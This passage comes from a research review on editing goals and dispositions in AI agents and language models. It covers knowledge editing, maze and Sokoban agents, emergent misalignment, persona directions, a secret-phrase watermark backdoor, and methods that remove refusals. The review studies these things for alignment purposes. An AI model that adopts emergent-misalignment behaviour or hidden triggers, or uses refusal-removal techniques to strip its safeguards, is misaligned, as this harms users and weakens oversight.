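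Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results and then tested larger numbers of edits. Performance held up to about 3,000 edits. In Llama3-8B, success on the edited facts had dropped to 49% at 5,000 edits, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000. They suggest that the edits may have used up the null space. That can't be the whole explanation, because success in another model, GPT-J, fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and was back at 98% at 10,000, though they could not tell whether that recovery was real.

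AlphaEdit's projection may contribute little to protecting the model. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that at the default threshold, the projector removes only a few dozen directions and leaves nearly all edits unchanged. Switching it off made little difference, because most of the protection came from a separate term that penalizes large edits of any kind. Lowering the threshold so that the projector removed more directions helped the model keep more of its neighboring facts, but it learned fewer new ones because the edit also needed some of the removed directions. The same problem appears in the table's row for *g* = (0.995, 0.1), where forbidding any use of the sensitive weight makes the edit cost twice as much as necessary.

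Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the projector with a price on each weight. They estimated its Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions respond to a small change in that weight, and added a penalty proportional to

*Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²*

where *Fᵢⱼ* is the Fisher information of one weight and *Δᵢⱼ* is the change to it. This is the capability cost *½ dᵀHd* with the interactions between weights left out, since a full table would be too large to compute. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score on neighboring facts was 75.7%, compared with 72.2% when every weight had the same price. Both versions learned 99.9% of the new facts. Knowing which weights matter helped, but only modestly.

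Ikram and colleagues set a hard limit based on curvature. Their method, CrispEdit, trains the model on the new facts but removes from each step the directions in which the capability loss curves sharply. They prove that, within one layer, every edit in AlphaEdit's exact null space also lies in the flat directions of their curvature measure, which may allow many more edits. An edit can change a layer's output without harming capability if the change doesn't affect later layers, and AlphaEdit rules such edits out. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit's projector rules out very little. But Ikram and colleagues argue that the exact null space is too small to be useful, so AlphaEdit has to loosen its threshold until the protection becomes weak.

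They compared the methods by making 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and letting it answer freely in a question-answering context. Before editing, the model solved 73.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions:

| Method | New facts answered correctly | GSM8K after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 50.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 76.0% |

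CrispEdit taught the model more facts than the other two methods did and preserved its math ability. Much of the overlap between these facts and the model's skills could therefore be removed. But when the researchers removed the question-answering context, CrispEdit's success fell to 57.4%, so many of its edits depended on that context too. Facts are also a favorable case, because a model can still do arithmetic after an edit makes it say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Researchers have had less success editing dispositions.

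The quadratic cost is also useful outside weight editing. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to changes in activations, and other researchers project updates in a similar way during training.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula *½ dᵀHd* is reliable only for small edits, because the measured curvature may not apply after a large change to the weights. Curable overlap often requires large changes, since the best edit avoids the sensitive weights by changing the others more. In a small image-recognition experiment, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the curvature whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. Replacing an AI's main goal might well require a larger change than that.

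The formula also assumes that the network is at a minimum of its loss. Developers usually stop training a language model before it gets there, so even a tiny edit can raise or lower the loss. CrispEdit and FisherEdit avoid this problem by penalizing movement away from the model's original predictions instead of increases in its loss. Before an edit, the model's predictions haven't changed, so this measure always starts at its minimum. However, it penalizes any change in the predictions, including one that corrects a mistake.

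The most serious limitation is that *H* covers only measured capabilities. In the two-weight example, suppose that an unmeasured skill depends on the second weight with a curvature of 100. The "best" edit, which puts nearly all the change in that weight, raises the loss on that skill by about 134*t*², whereas the crude edit along *g* raises it by 18*t*². An editor who optimizes against an incomplete list of skills can therefore do more harm than one who doesn't optimize at all, because the method shifts the change to where it least affects the measured skills, regardless of its effect on the others.

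Suresh and Hariharan may have seen a case of this. AlphaEdit's scores for learning new facts and preserving old ones matched the published results, but the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Those scores only compare the probabilities of particular answers, so they would not show whether a model writes coherently. A fault in the published code could also explain the incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine which was responsible.

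The goal measure has the same weakness as the capability measure, since an editor can calculate *g* only from situations they have thought to test.

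## Attempts to redirect small trained agents

Researchers have tried several times to find a goal inside a small agent and change it. Most of these agents were trained with reinforcement learning to move around grids or play simple games, so researchers can see what an agent is pursuing and whether it is still competent after an edit.

### A maze agent with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, on a network of 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to find cheese in 100,000 mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top right instead. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent outside its training conditions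 but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, the researchers could predict which way it would go 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that can only walk along corridors. The cheese seems to attract the agent more when it is close in a straight line, though the researchers are less sure of this than of the effect of walking distance. The agent therefore has at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. Someone who tested it only in mazes with the cheese nearby would see only one of these goals.

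They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to positions in the maze. They inspected these channels and found 11 whose activations were high where the cheese was. To check that the agent uses them, they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from a second maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior largely through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

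To redirect the agent, they then manually set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to a high value at a chosen position, leaving the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The agent often walked to that position and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and aimed the agent at every square in turn. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per-step probabilities rather than success rates. An agent that took each step correctly with probability 0.647 would finish a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

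The edit worked worst for squares far from the path between the bottom left, where the agent started, and the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in channels from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. Moving the real cheese to a square drew the agent there more reliably than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. This fits the point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that even a single system may contain several algorithms for pursuing cheese.

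### A new goal or a false belief?

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as a representation of the agent's goal. But the channels record where the cheese is, so editing them may only change where the agent represents the cheese as being, and leave its goal of reaching the cheese intact. Editing Othello-GPT's activations similarly changed its representation of the board.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference between the two, a vector, from its activations as it ran. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they show, it behaved as if it could not see the cheese. The same vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector had weakened a general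 desire for cheese, the cheese's position should not have mattered. Adding the vector instead did not make the agent seek cheese more.

The attraction to the corner was harder to remove. The researchers made a second vector by comparing each maze with a version whose top-right end reached higher. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, possibly because heading up and to the right was also a good way to find cheese in training. The habit would then be partly a goal and partly a navigation skill, and the network might have no separate component that an editor could switch off.

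The cheese results are encouraging on entanglement. The agent still found its way through corridors after the edit, so its ability to navigate does not depend on representing the cheese in its true location. In many places, however, the agent still pursued its old goal, and the researchers never gave it a new kind of object to seek.

### Switching between keys

A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, summarizes a University of Cape Town master's thesis on an agent trained to play Heist. In this game, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks that guard a gem. The agent mastered the game, but it also learned the order as a habit. In a maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

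In the Heist agent, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, whereas the maze agent had channels for its cheese. In one layer, the activations for different objects had an average correlation of 0.956 as the agent moved. The researchers found the same sharing when they broke the activations into simpler features. Because the agent had no separate channel for the blue key, an editor couldn't delete one to stop it from pursuing that key.

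The researchers found a much cruder method that worked, which was to add the same number to every activation in a layer. With an offset of +4.8 in a late layer, the agent went to the green key 94% of the time and still moved around the maze competently. Offsets in that layer sent it to the red key at most 52% of the time, and offsets in an earlier layer at most 75%. The agent chose the gem at most half the time, when they edited the first layer. It was hard to predict which offset would produce which target.

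A positive offset seems to work because it makes the network's activations look like those from later in the game, when the agent would already have the blue key. The activations are strongly negative in regions the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 by the end. As with the maze agent, the edit probably changes what the agent takes to be true without changing its habit of collecting the keys in order. This explanation doesn't cover negative offsets, which moved the agent toward the red key for reasons the researchers could not establish.

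Researchers had more precise control when they set the activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. The agent avoided those regions every time, even though nothing blocked its way, and went to an object elsewhere. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the same regions, whatever they contained, so the edit controlled where the agent went rather than which object it pursued.

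### Transplanting weights between agents

All these edits changed activations. Bush (2025), in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, tried changing weights as well. The agent was a transformer with 5 million weights, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The game rewards players the first time they complete each of many achievements. Bush chose Craftax because many different goals in the game require the same skills, which might encourage a network to develop one reasoning process that it can apply to any of them.

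Bush first looked for the agent's current aim in its activations. Linear probes accurately predicted which achievement the agent would complete next, which item it would gather or craft, and which square it would interact with, but probes given only the agent's observation of the game did just as well. For example, it is easy to guess what a player will do next if they have wood and are standing beside a crafting table. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent represents its aim separately from what it sees. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue a different aim.

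To redirect the agent through its weights, Bush made copies of it and trained each one further on a single new reward, such as killing cows, making torches, mining coal or placing stone on lava. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights. Bush then transplanted only the most changed weights from a copy into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to earn as much of the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

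This result resembles goal editing more closely than the activation experiments do, because the change is permanent and small. Five separate training runs on the same reward also changed many of the same weights, which would almost never happen by chance. However, the edit that Bush transplanted came from training an agent on the new goal, not from interpretability. Developers who could reliably train a powerful system on a new goal would have little need for goal editing.

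The transplants also did not uncover a goal slot. If the agent had one, different goals should involve different settings of the same weights. Instead, each goal had its own set of weights. Some sets overlapped heavily, such as those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, presumably because both tasks need the same fighting skills. When Bush transplanted two sets at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals. Every new goal was also something that the original game had rewarded or that had helped the agent get around. Bush thinks the transplants strengthened reflexes the agent already had, and that it is unclear how to use the method to give it an arbitrary goal.

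The experiment also doesn't show whether the edit reduced the agent's other capabilities. Bush measured how much of the new reward the agent earned, but not how well it still played the original game. Some skills clearly survived, since an agent can't mine coal without first making a pickaxe. But if a goal is the smallest set of weights that must change to redirect a system without losing capability, the transplants show only that the agent was redirected. They don't show that the old goals were gone, either, because an agent that kills more cows may still have all its earlier goals.

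In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how much of an old goal survives retraining. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would favor in 90% of held-out pairs.

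After the second round of training, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value it more and learned to value the new object's other feature less. As a result, training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences. Retraining therefore seems to add a new goal on top of the old one, at least when nothing in the second round penalizes the old one.

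### An agent that plans

None of these agents is known to contain the kind of search process that Wentworth hopes to retarget. The clearest example so far of such a process is in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how this network plans. The network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its activations back into itself. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move.

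The network stores its plan in what Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. Each channel is a grid laid over the level, and most represent a single direction of movement. A high value in a "down" channel at some square means a box on that square will be pushed down. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, the "down" channels are high on the first two squares of its route and the "right" channels on the next two. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

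The search that builds the plan starts from both ends:

1. The network detects the target in the image and raises the path channels on the squares beside it. On the square to the left of a target, for example, it raises a "right" channel, because a box pushed right from there would land on the target. It also starts a path at each box.
2. Small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, lengthen these paths one square at a time. They work backward from the target and forward from the box. Kernels that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
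3. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases the dead end and lets another route develop.
4. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test this account, they erased what individual channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

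They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move, and compared the results with edits based on probes from earlier work:

| Activations edited | Edits that produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the grid | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
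| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for the agent | 20.7% |

The path channels for the agent scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that networks can learn to pursue a goal by internal planning, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. This is evidence against the strongest doubts that training produces search at all. But the search is narrow, since the kernels encode how boxes move on a grid. The network also has an internal loop, which Vendrov pointed out transformers lack.

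### Where the Sokoban agent's goal is

The interventions in the table changed single moves but not the agent's aim of getting boxes onto targets. Changing that aim would mean changing what starts the backward search, which in this network is the set of weights that detect targets in the image and raise the path channels beside them. If those weights responded the same way to another kind of tile, the kernels should build paths to that tile instead. Nobody has reported trying this, and Bush considers retargeting infeasible in this environment.

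Such an edit would be harder than it sounds. The network also uses the targets to determine where to stop extending a path, so the new tile would have to serve that purpose too. The network receives the level as colored pixels, with red targets and brown boxes, and brown contains some red. Its first two layers only multiply and add, so changing how strongly they respond to red would also change how they respond to boxes. An editor could avoid this by editing later layers, but would then have to change many more weights consistently. Even a perfect edit would only let the agent push boxes to a different kind of tile. It could not give the agent a goal such as keeping the boxes apart, because that goal has no tile from which the search could start.

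The network's preference for short routes is much more entangled. The game gives a small penalty for every move, so the agent learned to take short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent the length of a plan. The search extends every path at about the same speed, so the shortest one usually connects first and suppresses the others. They confirmed this by giving the network two unfinished plans, for routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer path three squares short, it chose the shorter one.

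This agent's preference for short routes is a by-product of how its search runs, so there is no stored preference for an editor to reverse. Making the agent prefer long routes would mean changing the search, and with it the agent's ability to solve levels. An editor might be able to replace the agent's target without changing the planner, but the preference for short routes, which is also part of its goal, seems inseparable from the planner.

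Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planner while leaving the goal alone. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 levels, and in larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 allowed it to solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15. Larger factors could make its plans chaotic. Capability and goal were separable enough here for the researchers to improve planning without changing the goal, but goal editing requires changing the goal while preserving the capability.

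They found similar channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained separately, so the design isn't an accident of one training run. But they do not claim to understand the whole network. They could not label 21 of its 96 channels or explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

### From small agents to language models

A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives*, a post about finding goals in networks of this kind, argued that most toy models trained by reinforcement learning probably have no explicit objective, because representing one is useful only to a system that already has some internal search, and simple heuristics are enough for small tasks. This objection applies to most of these experiments. The Craftax agent fits the description, but the Sokoban agent is an exception. Failure to find a goal in a small network is therefore weak evidence about large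 ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a much larger network, GPT-OSS-20B, whose moves changed only when researchers replaced activations at every layer at once. Copying activations at a single layer from a grid that called for a different move never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. In 144 control cases where both grids called for the same move, the model always made that move, so the edit itself did no damage.

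This could mean that the model spreads information about its goal over many layers. But copying every layer's activations for the text that describes the grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid to read, so this success reveals little about where to intervene. The researchers also tested only three layers individually.

Two other findings suggest that a simple edit would be difficult. Small neural networks used as probes identified about 76% of the squares in 11-by-11 grids, but linear probes identified only 39%, so the model's map does not seem to lie along simple directions that an editor could adjust. The map also fades as the model reasons. Probe accuracy fell from 75% before the model's written reasoning to 60% after it, while accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An edit to the goal's position might therefore work at one stage and have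 little effect at a later one.

In most of these studies, the goal is something visible, such as a piece of cheese or a square on a grid. Researchers can move it, leave everything else the same, and see which activations change. This method would not find a lasting tendency to deceive people or gain influence, because such a tendency has no position to change. Small agents also have few skills for an edit to damage. An edited maze agent that can still move through corridors retains nearly all its abilities, but an edited language model could lose knowledge of chemistry or the ability to write code without anyone noticing at first.

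Larger models might be easier to redirect in one respect. Bush points out that language models were trained on so much text that they may already have learned goals about anything developers would want to aim them at, whereas the Craftax agent had only the aims it had learned from its game. However, a model can understand a goal well enough to describe it without being disposed to pursue it. For example, a language model can write convincingly about a character who wants power without wanting power itself. Someone editing the model would have to turn its understanding of a goal into a disposition to pursue it.

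## Attempts to edit dispositions out of language-model weights

Researchers have no established way to find a lasting goal inside a language model, so they have practiced on dispositions, which are broad tendencies such as honesty or malice. Their main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of this misbehavior disappeared when the users in the training examples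 asked for the same insecure code for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

Emergent misalignment is a good test of goal editing because researchers have the model from before and after the fine-tuning that caused it. They know which weights changed, and they can check whether an edit removes the malice without removing the other things the model learned. Editing a real goal would be harder, because a model that acquired a bad goal while learning everything else would have no clean earlier version to compare it with. A disposition is also only a stand-in for a goal, since a model can give malicious answers without steering toward any particular outcome.

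### A persona that exists before the bad training

Nadaf worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and three model organisms, models that other researchers had trained to have a known flaw. One gave bad medical advice, another risky financial advice, and the third reckless advice about extreme sports. Another language model scored their answers to unrelated questions for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

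Nadaf first looked for a malicious persona in the original model. He ran the model on the same answer twice, after one prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and another that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description. From many such pairs, Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. Each set of directions defines a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 would mean they were identical and chance would give about 0.0008. The model therefore seems to use much the same representation of a reckless speaker for all four subjects.

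In Nadaf's interpretation, bad advice is evidence about who is speaking, so training on it changes the model's default character as well as its answers on one subject. This could explain why training on one subject causes misalignment on others. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, without any bad training. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing the persona directions at run time, after fine-tuning, eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The fine-tuned model may have other ways of expressing the disposition, or the run-time method may be weaker.

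### Three edits that left the disposition in place

Nadaf then tried to remove the disposition from the weights after training. One edit was meant to remove a standing disposition to be malicious but keep the ability to portray a malicious character, which a novelist might want. Nadaf extracted directions for both, subtracted the ability directions from the disposition directions, and deleted what remained. If the two were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability. Instead, the ability fell slightly more, although the difference could have been chance and this was the least sensitive of the three tests.

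Fine-tuning adds a change *Δ* to the original weights. Subtracting all of *Δ* would restore the original model but erase everything the fine-tuning taught, so in another edit Nadaf subtracted only the part that lay along the persona directions. This part made up 0.3% of *Δ*, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of the three organisms. Where the edit had a measurable effect, it reduced the narrow behavior more than the broad disposition.

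The small size of this component is only part of the explanation. A small change in the right place can have a large effect, as when Bush redirected a game-playing agent by transplanting as little as 0.01% of its weights. The bigger problem was probably that Nadaf was editing the wrong directions. The edit relied on the assumption that if the persona appears along certain directions in the activations, the weights that write along those directions must have changed. But training can strengthen a persona in other ways. Suppose a late layer already produces the reckless persona whenever an earlier layer fails to detect danger. Training could make the persona appear more often by changing only the earlier layer, which would leave no changes to undo in the weights that write the persona.

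Nadaf's measurements fit this account. The edit directions overlapped with the misalignment direction in weight space about as much as expected by chance. Nadaf also built a different set of weight directions from the three organisms' updates, called the write core, and found that the changes from fine-tuning were roughly a hundred times more concentrated there.

Researchers had seen a similar mismatch with facts. ROME, the method used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, chose where to edit by restoring activations and seeing which ones brought back the correct answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that where this tracing locates a fact barely predicts where an edit will succeed, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Latents to Wires*. Information may pass through one layer on its way to the answer even though an edit at another layer could change the answer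 just as well.

Nadaf's last edit removed the persona directions from the weight matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations. To check whether the disposition was gone, Nadaf pushed the edited model's activations along those directions and measured how strong a push brought the misbehavior back. If the edit had worked, a stronger push should have been needed, but the misbehavior returned at the same push strength as in the unedited model. This result alone is weak evidence that the edit failed, because the push directly supplies what the edit was supposed to stop the weights from producing. However, Nadaf also extracted the persona again from the edited model, and about 97% of it lay within the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

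The edited model also shifted toward misaligned answers when Nadaf added a trigger prompt, enough to pass the threshold for the disposition's return. Suppression can therefore make a disposition depend on a trigger, and tests without that trigger would miss it. Nadaf ran this test at only one strength, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

These failures don't show that every weight edit would fail. All three edits translated the persona directions into weights in the same way, and Nadaf did not try editing the write core after training. The results also come from a single base model, and Nadaf measured the probabilities it assigned to prepared good and bad answers but did not judge answers it wrote freely.

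### What it cost to intervene during training

Nadaf had more success during training, but every intervention that reduced misalignment also had a measurable cost:

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona from activations | 27.7% → 0% | Narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to 0 |
| Remove the persona from weight updates | 26.7% → 26.6% | Narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.819 |
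| Block weight updates in the write core | 22.6% → 20.9% | Score for portraying a bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50 |

The loss of the narrow behavior in the table's first row, giving reckless advice, is hard to interpret. Nadaf measured that behavior on the same alignment scale as the broad misbehavior, so anything that improved all the model's answers would have reduced it. The intervention may have removed a malicious disposition or the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf did not run the tests that would distinguish these.

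Blocking updates in the write core more clearly damaged the model's ability to portray a bad character. Blocking the same number of random directions left its score for this at 9.56, so the damage came from blocking the write core specifically. A model that can't represent a bad character may be worse at writing a villain or anticipating what a scammer will do. This is a concrete case of entanglement, though Nadaf tried only one strength of the constraint, and a weaker one might have done less damage.

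Nadaf also found that the model's loss curves about seven times as sharply in the write core as in a random set of directions. By the quadratic formula for damage, an edit of a given size would therefore do about seven times as much damage there. Nadaf did not check whether harmless fine-tuning would produce an equally sensitive core, so the sensitivity may have nothing to do with malice.

### Do safety and usefulness share directions?

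Ponkshe and colleagues, who could not separate safety from math skill by direction, looked for safety directions in two kinds of weight change, one from general alignment training and one from training specifically on safe answers. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix of changes into separate directions and ranks them by size:

*Δ = UΣVᵀ*

The first *k* columns of *U*, written *Uₖ*, give the strongest directions. Multiplying a later update by *UₖUₖᵀ* gives the part of the update that lies in those directions, which can then be subtracted from the update. If these directions were specific to safety, updates from harmful training should have had a larger share of their size in them than updates from math training. The two shares were about the same, and no larger than the share in random directions.

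Ponkshe and colleagues measured how these directions affected math and harmful answers, and concluded that subspaces that amplify safe behavior also amplify useful behavior. However, the effects were often only slightly larger than those of random directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the strongest 75% of directions from a harmful update gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions.

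They also compared the updates with one another and found the most overlap between harmful training and math training. In the models trained specifically on safe answers, math training and safety training overlapped most. If a model had a separate region for safety, the most overlap should have been between alignment training and harmful training, since they push safety in opposite directions. Similarly, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from math prompts.

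The largest model in the study had only 7 billion parameters, which may matter because other researchers have found that larger models keep some harmful behavior more separate.

### Deleting individual weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found much more separation in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They worked with individual weights instead of broad directions. For each weight *W*, they calculated

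*W × ∂L/∂W*

where *L* is the model's loss on a set of harmful answers. The result estimates how much deleting the weight would affect the model's ability to produce those answers. They also scored each weight's importance for ordinary tasks, then deleted the weights that mattered for harmful answers and spared any that ranked highly for ordinary ones. This is a rough version of the least damaging edit, with each weight treated separately.

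Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers by deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they disabled the model's refusals and wrote the beginning of a harmful answer for it. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, with the largest drop in following instructions. The edited models also refused some harmless questions about finance.

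This edit removed a capability more than a disposition. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests. Harmful answers were less entangled with other capabilities in models that had been through alignment training, and in larger models. Orgad and colleagues could not separate the two in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and at 7 billion parameters they could do so only by significantly impairing the other capabilities. The separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. The disagreement with Ponkshe and colleagues may therefore come from the size of the models, the method of editing or both.

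Orgad and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, using the same base model as Nadaf and the same three kinds of bad advice. They deleted the relevant weights before training the models on the bad advice. The edited models learned to give bad advice on the training subject as well as unedited models did, but they misbehaved much less on other subjects. Deleting weights identified from one subject often worked for another, while deleting random weights had no such effect. The broad disposition and the narrow behavior were therefore at least partly separable, which Nadaf's interventions had failed to show. The edits mostly preserved capability, although one caused a significant drop in coding performance.

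However, this prevented emergent misalignment rather than reversing it, and finding the weights required answers from a model that had already gone through the bad training. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers did not reliably prevent emergent misalignment, so a model's ability to help with harmful requests seems to depend on different weights from its tendency to become malicious.

Weight arithmetic, another possible remedy, treats the difference between two versions of a model as a vector that researchers can add, subtract or scale. According to Orgad and colleagues, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger used this approach to suppress harmful behavior in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), and found that the updates behind emergent misalignment share directions in weight space. These directions resemble Nadaf's write core, and are a more promising target than the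 persona directions because they come from the changes training made to the weights. The target is also closer to a goal than a fact or a skill is.

Weight changes don't always combine predictably. When Nadaf added the changes from four separate fine-tunes on bad data, the combined model moved toward misaligned answers less than three of the four individual models did. Subtracting one of these changes from a model that contains many others may therefore not have the same effect as it would in isolation.

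### Removing identities and refusals

Jin and colleagues removed a wider range of targets, most of them shallower than a disposition. Their method starts with a written description of what to remove, such as a model's claim to be Qwen. It scores each component by how strongly that component pushes the model toward words that express the target, then sets the outputs of the highest-scoring components to zero. The target often comes back in another form. After one round of edits, a model that had called itself Qwen named Alibaba, the company that makes Qwen, because other components still carried the identity. The method uses each such answer to choose which components to zero next. Once the target no longer appears, the method restores as many components as it can without bringing the target back.

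The final edits varied greatly in size and in their effect on IFEval, a test of following instructions:

| Target removed | Components closed | IFEval before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted watermark, one location | 1 | Within about 1 point |
| Implanted watermark, three locations | 148 | 79.5% → 64.5% |
| Qwen's claim to be Qwen | 38 | 82.1% → 79.1% |
| GLM's false claim to be Claude | 4 | Within about 1 point |
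| GLM's refusal to write adult fiction | 42 | 78.0% → 60.6% |

Jin and colleagues had trained the watermark into Qwen themselves. After a secret phrase, the model would say that two different strings were equal. The behavior looked the same whether they installed it in one layer or three, but the three-layer version was much harder to remove. The difficulty of removing a behavior can therefore depend on how the network stores it.

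None of these targets was a goal. An identity claim is closer to a stored fact, and few skills should depend on it. Refusal is a disposition, and removing it from GLM reduced capability far more, although the loss was only about 5 points with step-by-step reasoning turned on. A simpler method, which removes a single refusal direction from the activations, preserved benchmark scores but left some refusals in two of the three model setups. Jin and colleagues removed every refusal their tests could detect, but their method reduced capability more.

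### Removing skills with SCALPEL

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) removed skills by training a small addition to each weight matrix they edited. The additions, limited to two directions per matrix, made the model less able to tell right answers from wrong ones on a chosen task. To protect other skills, the training penalized any effect the additions had on ordinary text.

In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on translation, 21 on common sense, 28 on moral reasoning and 43 on working out which person a sentence refers to. The average score across 24 kinds of task, originally 0.50, stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Even in a small model, then, skills that might be expected to share many mechanisms were separable to a useful degree.

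SCALPEL's results are only indirectly encouraging for goal editing, because SCALPEL removes one skill and keeps the others, while a goal editor would need to change what a system pursues and keep all its skills. The 20-point drop in accuracy is also well short of complete removal. The training only made right and wrong answers more equally likely, so the underlying knowledge may have remained. Fu and colleagues did not report whether a little further training would restore the skills.

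### Telling removal from suppression

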